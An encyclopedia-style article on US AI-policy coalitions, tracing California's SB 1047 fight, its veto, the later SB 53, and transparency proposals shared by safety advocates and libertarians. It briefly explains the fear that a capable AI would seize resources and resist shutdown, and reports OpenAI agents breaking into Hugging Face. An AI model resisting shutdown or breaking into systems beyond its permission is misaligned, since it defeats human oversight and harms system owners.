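# Political alliances between AI safety advocates and techno-optimist or libertarian groups

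## The political camps and what each wants from AI law

In the United States, people who want laws against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly sought allies among groups that usually oppose regulation. The two most important are techno-optimists and libertarians. Techno-optimists believe that faster technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that regulation usually does more harm than good. Libertarians oppose AI rules because they favor limited government, free speech and open markets, whatever they think of the technology. Between 2024 and 2026, safety advocates agreed with parts of both groups on a few measures but fought them over many more. By the 2026 congressional elections, rival political committees focused on AI were spending tens of millions of dollars. Safety advocates also worked with populists, trade unions and child-safety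 groups.

AI safety advocates need allies because they are few. Eight in ten Americans say they support AI regulation even if it slows innovation, according to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* (2026), so public opinion is not the main obstacle. Organised support is much smaller. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a March 2026 rally outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, a leading AI company, that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One rally is weak evidence of a movement's size, but a turnout that small would not convince legislators that the movement is a voting bloc.

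### Safety advocates

Safety advocates, whom some writers call "safetyists", are people and groups whose main aim in AI policy is to prevent catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI, meaning mass casualties, damage on a very large scale, or the loss of human control over the systems. They fear misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. They also fear the model itself, because a highly capable system with almost any goal would pursue it better by gathering resources and preventing its own shutdown. This could bring it into conflict with humans, who hold the resources and could shut it down, and nobody yet knows how to specify a goal that reliably rules out that conflict.

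The Future of Life Institute, which says it aims to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies, published the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months. Other prominent figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger since the 2000s, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The laws they want would mainly apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, lists licences for frontier models, compulsory audits before release and an international regime to coordinate standards. Tran's example is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

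Members of the camp disagree about how much to ask for. The plan from Kokotajlo's group depends on a joint regulatory regime with China, as Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). By November 2026, others were urging companies and countries to stop even if their rivals did not. Alexander argued against that strategy, and Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). An ally who makes a deal with one part of the camp cannot be sure that the rest will honour it.

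### Accelerationists and the tech right

Accelerationists are techno-optimists who campaign for faster AI development under few rules. Their label comes from "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which anonymous accounts on X launched in 2022 as a parody of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* (2026) reports that *Forbes* identified the physicist Guillaume Verdon in 2023 as the man behind the best-known of those accounts.

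*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), sets out the underlying case. He argues that everything good depends on growth, which has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. In his view, only technology can sustain growth indefinitely, because developed societies are losing population and natural resources are limited. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that markets steer technology better than planners do because buyers and sellers have relevant knowledge that never reaches a central authority. To support his claim that the public keeps most of the gain, he cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that creators of technology capture about 2% of the value they produce.

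Andreessen describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that can be used against disease, car crashes and pandemics. He argues that slowing it down kills the people it would have saved, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". His list of enemies includes regulatory capture, the phrase "existential risk", and the precautionary principle, which he blames for holding back civilian nuclear power.

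The nuclear comparison is partly persuasive, since a rule that prevents visible accidents can cause deaths that nobody counts. But Andreessen does not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, and he treats worry about one as a symptom of demoralisation. Nordhaus's figure describes how the gains from innovation have been shared, so it cannot be used to estimate the odds of an unprecedented disaster.

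The tech right consists of the investors, founders and officials who brought these views into the second Trump administration and gave them a nationalist turn. Its main fear is that China will overtake the United States. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) names David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, along with Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The last three founded Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. According to Kate Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), the network holds that regulation entrenches the biggest companies and helps China, and that one federal statute should replace state laws. Hindustan Times reports that President Trump went further in September 2026, calling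 AI's supposed risks to humanity a "hoax" and the people who wanted a slowdown "treasonists".

### Libertarians

Libertarian and free-market think tanks often side with the tech right on AI bills, for reasons that would apply to almost any technology. The best known are the Cato Institute, the Mercatus Center, the R Street Institute, TechFreedom and the Abundance Institute. They most fear a government that controls a new medium together with a few favoured companies.

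They object that AI regulation is prone to regulatory capture. A licence or compulsory audit costs roughly the same for any company, so it is a heavier burden on a small one. The agency that issues the licences depends on large companies for expertise, and those companies can afford to lobby it for years. As a result, they argue, a rule meant to restrain large companies ends up keeping their competitors out. According to Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, this suspicion took hold early because Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft both floated the idea of a new federal agency for AI in 2023. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, told the British Parliament that speculative claims of risk must not give large AI companies "a government-protected cartel".

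Libertarians object to AI law on free-speech grounds because a language model takes in and produces text. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and libertarians argue that a rule about what a developer may publish at least partly regulates speech. People still disagree about how far that protection extends to a trained model.

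Libertarians also argue that existing fraud, negligence and product-liability rules apply to people who cause harm with AI, so courts can deal with injuries as they occur and legislators need not guess at them beforehand. Adam Thierer made the general version of this argument in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a Mercatus book. The newest complaint is the number of state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that at a Washington panel in May 2026, Jennifer Huddleston of Cato warned of a "patchwork" that could disrupt innovation, and Andy Jung of TechFreedom added that the patchwork becomes harder to replace the longer Congress waits.

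Reliance on the courts is the weakest of these arguments where catastrophe is concerned, because a court can award damages only after the harm, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who is close to the camp, argues in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) that markets and liability suits often handle catastrophic tail risks badly and that deliberate regulation is often necessary for them. He also dislikes heavy rules and worries that a frightened government will overreach.

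### Populists and critics of present-day harms

Populists on the left and right oppose AI companies as an unaccountable elite. In an earlier edition of her guide *The AI Factions*, Gage writes that left-leaning populists start from who has power, while every other camp starts from what AI is. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed a "robot tax" to pass gains from automation to displaced workers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants audits of algorithms and copyright protection for artists. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, campaigns against tech "oligarchs", a term Sanders also uses. Bannon and Sanders both appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026, an event the Future of Life Institute lists among its projects.

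Critics of present-day harms care most about problems such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes and lost jobs. Two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that AI is a "normal" technology comparable to electricity or the internet. According to Tran, this group favours wider consumer-protection powers for the Federal Trade Commission, audits for bias in hiring, and antitrust action against the largest firms.

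Relations between these critics and safety advocates have been poor. When the 2023 pause letter appeared, many of the critics replied that it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms the industry was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace much of the quarrel to a factual disagreement over uncontrollable AI agents, which safety advocates expect eventually and the critics consider nearly impossible for the foreseeable future. Their values also differ. Safety advocates tend to consider the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the critics give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Yet both sides distrust the companies' assurances and support many of the same policies, so they can agree more easily on the text of a bill than on the reasons for it.

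### Defensive acceleration

A month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a reply that partly agreed with it. Buterin accepts that technology has brought enormous gains and that delaying it by even a decade does great harm. He also sympathises with accelerationists' complaints about slow drug approval. But he disagrees with Andreessen about how progress happens. He writes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one solves, but only because people set out to solve it. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. He also argues that AI differs in kind from earlier inventions, because it could overtake human intelligence and, in the worst case, leave no survivors to correct the mistake.

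Buterin's alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, preferably without a central authority in charge. Examples include ultraviolet light and air filters against airborne disease, secure operating systems, cryptography and crowd-sourced fact-checking. The "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or "differential", the last because d/acc derives from what effective altruists call differential technology development. Buterin presents d/acc as something several camps could adopt under their own names. Accelerationists could see it as acceleration with more care about direction, and libertarians as a pragmatic approach that tolerates some government action now to prevent much worse losses of freedom later.

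The acknowledgements suggest this was more than wishful thinking. Buterin thanks Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, in the same line as Sriram Krishnan, who was then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz and later became an AI adviser in Trump's White House.

As a legislative programme, d/acc is much less developed. Buterin admits that his defensive technologies, such as better air filters, leave open the problem of stopping a superintelligent system. He turned to regulation in a follow-up, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bitcoinist quotes him as starting with liability rules and holding a "soft pause" in reserve in case those prove too weak. Few accelerationists would consider such a pause a form of accelerationism. To make it possible, chips in the largest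 computing centres would need new signatures from several international bodies every week. By withholding their signatures, those bodies could cut the world's computing capacity by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

Buterin, the person best placed to bridge the camps, agreed with safety advocates about the danger, but he did not join the political campaign that grew up around him either. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had raised about $500 million from cryptocurrency he gave it in 2021. In March 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, he said that he did not share its new focus on political action, because large, well-funded campaigns can end in solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile".

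### What could unite the camps, and what divides them

Accelerationists, more than critics of present-day harms, share safety advocates' expectation that AI will transform the world. Andreessen welcomes an "intelligence takeoff", while Yudkowsky expects one and fears it. Many safety advocates also favor technology and markets in every field except frontier AI, as the reception of d/acc indicates. They would build houses and power stations faster, for example.

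A proposed AI law is worth having if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the harm it does by delaying benefits and giving power to officials. That expected loss is the chance that frontier AI causes a catastrophe without the law, multiplied by the share of the risk the law would remove and by the loss a catastrophe would cause. The camps disagree about these quantities. Andreessen in effect sets the chance of catastrophe near zero. A libertarian may accept that the chance is worrying and still oppose the law, on the grounds that officials will carry it out in a way that removes little of the risk and does a lot of harm.

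Evidence can change people's positions on the first of these disagreements. In spring 2026 Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model with extraordinary hacking ability, and Ball reports that Sacks then seemed to accept that such models need a staggered release. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* (2026) reports that Altman reversed his position after OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face that summer, saying that it might be time to slow down. Trump did not change his position.

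But the same evidence can deepen distrust of government, because a more powerful system is more dangerous when a state or a licensed monopoly controls it. Buterin asked his social-media followers whether they would rather see advanced AI controlled by a single body or delayed by ten years for everyone. He ran nine versions of the poll, with companies, governments and international bodies as the monopolist, and delay won every time. The samples were small and self-selected, but the results suggest that some people who would reject a licensing agency might accept a limit that binds everyone equally.

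### How a bill becomes law, or fails to

Both the states and Congress can regulate AI, and the states have done most of the regulating so far. A state bill needs a majority in the legislature and the governor's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Congress can displace state law on the same subject, a power called preemption. It can displace every state rule in the field or, under floor preemption, only those weaker than the federal rule.

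Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so a party-line AI bill could not pass by the ordinary route. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority through reconciliation, provided that their clauses deal with spending or revenue. Sponsors who lack the votes for a separate bill often try to attach its text to one that Congress needs to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation or a government funding bill. Opponents must then get the clause removed or vote against the whole package.

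These rules favour whoever wants to prevent something. Forty-one senators can stop an ordinary bill without agreeing on a single alternative.

### Three kinds of alliance

In some alliances, the partners want the same law, though perhaps for different reasons. Mehlman and Perault note that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, introduced a bill on AI accountability together even though they had been on opposite sides of her bills against anti-competitive conduct by technology companies. Such alliances can write legislation, but they need more agreement than other kinds do.

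Other alliances need only a shared opponent. When Andreessen Horowitz warned the British Parliament about capture by large AI companies, the Open Markets Institute, a group that wants those companies broken up, gave the same warning. The two groups agreed on nothing that should come afterwards. Such an alliance is easy to form and well suited to blocking a bill, but it tends to dissolve once the threat has passed. Tran overlooks this when she treats the defeat of a proposed ban on state AI laws as the start of a governing coalition. Her model is the packinghouse workers' union of the 1940s, whose Black and white members joined forces. But those workers all wanted higher wages, and the opponents of the ban had no equivalent demand in common.

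The remaining kind is a trade in which each partner gives up something it values less for something it values more. It can work between people who disagree completely about the likelihood of catastrophe, so it suits safety advocates and the tech right. One such bargain, proposed in October 2025, would exchange federal safety rules for preemption. The risk is in the timing, because preemption can take effect the day a bill is signed, while a safety rule may depend on an agency writing it later and a future administration enforcing it.

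Brad Carson co-founded Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation and has backing from Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that he expects a bipartisan federal bill to require compromise on how easily the government could shut down a dangerous model, and on whether the bill should cover only existential risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots.

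## California's SB 1047 and the split of 2024

The camps had to take sides on a specific bill when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Almost all of the bill dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models. Investors, several large AI companies, free-market think tanks and eight California Democrats in Congress campaigned against it over the summer. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

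### What the bill required

The bill applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training both used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the first threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the thresholds for operations, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

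The bill's final text, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), listed the "critical harms" that developers had to guard against. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime, and other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it focused on what a model added to an attacker's abilities.

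Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" remained. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The bill protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

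The shutdown requirement covered only models and copies that the developer controlled. The developer did not need to be able to switch off a model that someone else had downloaded and was running on their own machines.

The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an injunction. The court would decide whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", partly by comparing its protocol with those of other companies with similarly powerful models.

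### The supporters and their reasons

Three organisations sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the most clearly motivated by concern about catastrophe, since its sister organisation had published a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, a youth group, spoke more generally of protecting the public from AI-related harms. The third, Economic Security California Action, is a progressive economic group. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, its director, Teri Olle, stressed the "outsized influence and unchecked power" of big technology companies.

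Olle's group brought its own proposal, a public computing cluster for academics and startups called CalCompute. Scott Alexander gave the supporters' side on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources among them. He believes somebody made a deal to combine the two groups' proposals in one bill.

The scientists who backed SB 1047 did so because of catastrophic risk. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote about the "severe risks" of the next generation of AI and called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

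Elon Musk's motive is harder to identify. He had signed the 2023 pause letter, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, advised Musk's company xAI. But Musk's public reason, given in a post reproduced by iSideWith, was that he had favoured AI regulation for over 20 years, as he would for any product that might endanger the public. That argument would also support ordinary product regulation. His endorsement mattered mainly because he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology.

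According to Alexander, the letter to Newsom from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, was about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs. People in show business showed more interest in existential risk in a later open letter. Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, observed that some of the actors who supported it dismissed the possibility of catastrophe altogether. Yet the bill contained nothing about voices or acting jobs. At this stage, safety advocates could get help from people worried about present-day harms without addressing those harms in the bill.

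### The opponents and their reasons

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) set out the investors' case in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm argued that the bill would catch startups, because many had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. This does not follow, since the bill counted the computing cost of a single training run, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model. The firm also noted that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest models would use ten times as much in about twenty months. But the bill's dollar threshold would still have excluded any model that cost less than $100 million to train.

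Its other objections were more fundamental. It argued that the bill put an excessive, and therefore unconstitutional, burden on interstate commerce, and that federal law already punished people who built bioweapons or attacked computer networks. American technology law usually applies once a product reaches consumers, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated companies during development. This was the main complaint of a coalition that included the R Street Institute, TechFreedom and NetChoice, in R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). The coalition wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI and leave its developers alone. It also called the harms in the bill theoretical, because nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties.

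Anthropic (2024), which did not support the bill at the time, gave the best reply to the point about misuse in a letter of 23 July. It wrote that a court would rightly refuse to blame a laptop manufacturer if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. But AI developers can train their models to refuse to help with such plans, so Anthropic argued that they should have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

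That reply is weaker for open models, which anyone can download and alter. The bill held the original developer responsible for altered versions until someone had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third as much computing power as its original training. The Assembly committee's analysts put GPT-4's training data at roughly 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000. The analysts doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a range. Open-source developers had good reason to worry, even though claims that the bill would put a "kill switch" in every downloaded model were false. Mozilla, which champions open-source software, joined Google among the critics, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

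Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected for a different reason. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she complained that the bill was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses. Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and five other House Democrats then asked Newsom to veto the bill, which former Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed. Local industry may have influenced some of them. Industry Insider's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* lists Lofgren, Khanna and Eshoo as representing San Jose, Santa Clara and Palo Alto, all in or near Silicon Valley.

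The R Street coalition quoted the eight Democrats approvingly in its letter. Their alliance was based only on opposition to the bill, since R Street wanted fewer rules for developers and Lofgren wanted more attention to harms the bill left out.

OpenAI, Google and Meta also criticized the bill. OpenAI preferred federal regulation, as ThePrint reported, while Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Their opposition makes it very unlikely that they were behind the bill, though Alexander goes further and considers it proof that the bill was never a scheme by big companies to capture their regulator. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that the few companies subject to the law would later gain influence over how the state applied it. A company that opposed the bill could still benefit in this way.

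### The August amendments

In a July letter, Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener adopted all of its proposed changes, and might or might not if he adopted only some. The letter therefore makes it possible to test what the amendments achieved. Anthropic objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred, to a new state agency with vague powers, and to provisions that had little to do with catastrophe. It wanted the state to make companies publish safety plans, punish them for lying about those plans, and hold them partly liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

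Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained them in Calvin, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The main concessions were these:

- Civil penalties would now require actual harm or an imminent threat. This answered Anthropic and others who feared that officials would punish companies for choosing the wrong precautions in a field without settled methods.
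- Executives would no longer certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Andreessen Horowitz had warned that this would expose founders to criminal liability for misjudging a risk, and Anthropic had asked for the change as well.
- The planned Frontier Model Division disappeared. An existing body, the Government Operations Agency, took over its main duties under a nine-member board. Anthropic had wanted the division abolished, and Andreessen Horowitz had complained about its discretion.
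- Developers would owe "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance". The old wording asked a developer to vouch for the result, while the new one asked whether it had taken sensible precautions. At Anthropic's request, the quality of a company's safety plan became part of that judgment.
- Fine-tuning gained its permanent $10 million threshold, mainly for the benefit of open-source developers. Anthropic had proposed a similar figure.
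- The text no longer named shutdown or deletion of a model as something a court could order, although a court could still grant an injunction. Anthropic had called deletion an extreme remedy.
- Developers and cloud companies would not have to publish uniform prices, a requirement that startups, larger companies and Anthropic had all criticised.
- Developers would have to specify their tests before releasing a model and no longer before training it, since they often work out how to test a model as they go.
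- Contractors could use the developer's internal channel for whistleblowers and would not need their own. Anthropic had wanted to drop the contractor rules entirely.

Other changes made the bill stricter. Companies now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, instead of sending them only to the state. Auditors faced binding rules and penalties for misrepresentation. Wiener also narrowed the exception for public information, so that a developer could not avoid responsibility merely because an expert could have worked out how to make a bioweapon from obscure virology papers.

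Anthropic did not get every change it wanted. Wiener kept the customer checks for cloud companies and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred. In its second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but said it was not certain. Alexander counts this as support, but the company never asked Newsom to sign.

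According to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), Wiener said he had met the industry's core concerns. The concessions moved one company from opposition to cautious approval, but other critics still opposed the bill. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised the new public reporting rules but asked the Assembly to reject the bill, arguing that the science of AI safety was too immature to support it. Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature. On 27 August, the R Street coalition accepted that the supporters had amended the bill in good faith but said that no amendment could fix a law aimed at development. It also complained that CalCompute, which it might have welcomed, had shrunk to a feasibility study.

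### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, before the summer campaign. The Assembly approved the amended version 49 to 15, and the Senate then gave its final approval 29 to 9, as Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Senate votes against the bill rose from one to nine while its text became milder. The Assembly's 49 votes were five short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

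Most voters seem to have favoured the bill. Alexander reports that after opponents ran a survey with loaded questions, the two sides agreed on neutral wording for another poll, which found Californians in favour by 62% to 25%. But such a poll does not show how many of those in favour would have punished Newsom for a veto.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might have to act without Congress. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based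 on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Alexander found the first reason absurd, since opponents had demanded that the bill exempt small developers and supporters had gladly agreed. He is right that hardly anyone in the dispute wanted the bill to cover small models. The second reason had real support, because it resembled the R Street coalition's demand for rules on misuse. But it deals poorly with the harms the bill covered. As Alexander points out, a terrorist group that fine-tunes a model to help with an attack will not obey a rule about high-risk uses, so the company that trained the model is the last party in the chain that is likely to comply with the law.

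Alexander suspects that donors mattered more than either argument. The investor Ron Conway, who apparently lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had rallied technology companies behind him. Two other prominent investors, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, also opposed the bill. This gives Newsom a plausible motive, but Alexander's sources were on the losing side, and he offers no direct evidence that a donor changed the decision.

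### A federal bill to forbid such laws

Some opponents wanted more than a veto. Ball, Brian Chau and the lawyer Van Lindberg drafted a model federal bill that would prevent any state from passing a law like SB 1047. Chau, who ran the accelerationist group Alliance for the Future, introduced it in his newsletter, From the New World. The draft would have Congress find that AI needs a uniform approach and that the federal government has the expertise on national security. States could still regulate particular uses of AI, such as fraud, deepfakes or medicine. Chau was open that the draft left those laws alone for political reasons, since existing industries liked the current arrangement and would fight any attempt to displace it.

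Liability would begin with a "rebuttable presumption" that the user is responsible. Someone harmed by the misuse of a model would bring a claim against the user who misused it. If the user could show that a failure of the model caused the harm, the developer might have to share or assume responsibility.

This could work well for ordinary fraud, where the culprit is often the right person to sue. It would do much less about a biological attack, because the attacker might be dead or penniless and would have little reason to gather evidence against the developer. The draft removed the states' power to make developers take precautions and did not give it to a federal agency. Ball's own 2025 federal proposal would combine preemption with safety duties.

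Some Democrats also favored leaving the matter to Washington. Lofgren and Eshoo recalled defending California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but said the state should defer to Congress on this subject.

### Overreach, or opposition to any binding rule

The evidence that safety advocates overreached comes mostly from the bill's early versions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a version that relied on a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after later modifications. Nobody had tests that could establish this with confidence. The provisions for price schedules and a new agency gave critics more to attack and did little to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that supporters had recognised only very late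 how much such burdens hurt the bill politically. The company had an interest in lighter rules, but its change of position shows that earlier amendments might have won it over sooner.

They would probably not have won over Andreessen Horowitz or the R Street coalition. Both objected to regulating development at all, and meeting that objection would have required removing the bill's central duty of care. Alexander reached the same conclusion about the bill's opponents in general. When Ball suggested after the veto that safety advocates split the bill into separate measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, Alexander replied that the advocates had already weakened it considerably and that the big companies had ignored every concession. He asked Ball to show that a slightly weaker bill would satisfy some of the opponents.

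Lofgren and Eshoo had said that they would support SB 1047's whistleblower protections, and they liked public reporting. Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces that bill's emphasis on transparency partly to the dispute over SB 1047, and notes that it dropped the earlier bill's liability for developers. SB 53 also did not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, though a 2025 version would have made them disclose whether they had it. To get a bill signed, Wiener therefore had to give up most of what would have compelled companies to reduce risks rather than report them.

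The predictions of economic disaster look exaggerated, though the evidence is thin. Alexander found that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average on the first trading day after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have restored about a third of any value investors expected the law to destroy. Ordinary daily movements could hide a modest effect, and the figures exclude unlisted startups, but these shares should still have outperformed the index if investors had expected the law to be devastating.

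The defeat also made safety advocates reconsider whom to work with. The podcaster Rob Wiblin asked whether they should join a "popular front" for a broader bill that would also address the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Ball urged them not to. He regarded most safety advocates as fellow techno-optimists and feared that such an alliance would turn AI safety into a general movement against technology. Alexander had once assumed that the left would never accept safety advocates as allies, but sympathetic articles in the socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs* changed his mind. He proposed comparing the offers from Ball and the socialists and accepting the better one.

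## Transparency and private auditing: measures both camps could accept

Ball soon made his side of the offer more specific. On 15 October 2024, sixteen days after the veto, he and Daniel Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME. Ball was then a research fellow at Mercatus and wrote the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless policy changes. The two men still disagreed about SB 1047, but they proposed four transparency measures that a government could impose or companies could adopt voluntarily.

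When a frontier company first observed a major new capability in one of its models, as defined in its own safety plan, it would announce this without revealing how it had achieved it. The federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could pass on the news without naming the company. Companies would also publish their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their models to behave, so that users could tell intended behaviour from a fault. They would publish safety cases, which give their reasons for believing that a model will follow its intended principles or at least will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive passages from the safety cases, which would not need official approval. The law would protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks, with the whistleblower clauses in SB 1047 as a starting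 point.

Ball could sign because none of this let an agency forbid a model. Disclosure also addressed a worry he shares with libertarians, that a misinformed public might pass "clueless laws". Kokotajlo could sign because he considers secrecy part of the danger. If only a few companies and senior officials knew that a world-changing system existed, nobody else could object in time.

Ball and Kokotajlo could agree on disclosure without accepting each other's estimate of the risk. Ball could hope the disclosures would show that heavier rules were unnecessary, while Kokotajlo could expect them to show that such rules were needed. Their agreement left open what should happen once the evidence came in.

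Others were making similar proposals. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a growing coalition for transparency that included Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic published its own proposal in 2025 and argued in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that disclosure would help policymakers decide whether further regulation was justified. Ball restated his case in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He wrote that AI can already give meaningful help with hacking and synthetic biology, and that this justifies modest action, but that government instructions on how to reduce those risks would probably cause more problems than they solved. Most frontier developers already wrote safety documents, so requiring them to publish those documents would add little burden.

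### How a disclosure law works

California enacted part of this programme in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. It does not require companies to publish model specifications or announce new capabilities during development. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments the state can enforce.

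SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which must have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen. This threshold addresses the complaint that the law would crush startups. It also partly matches the approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which proposed that statutes cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

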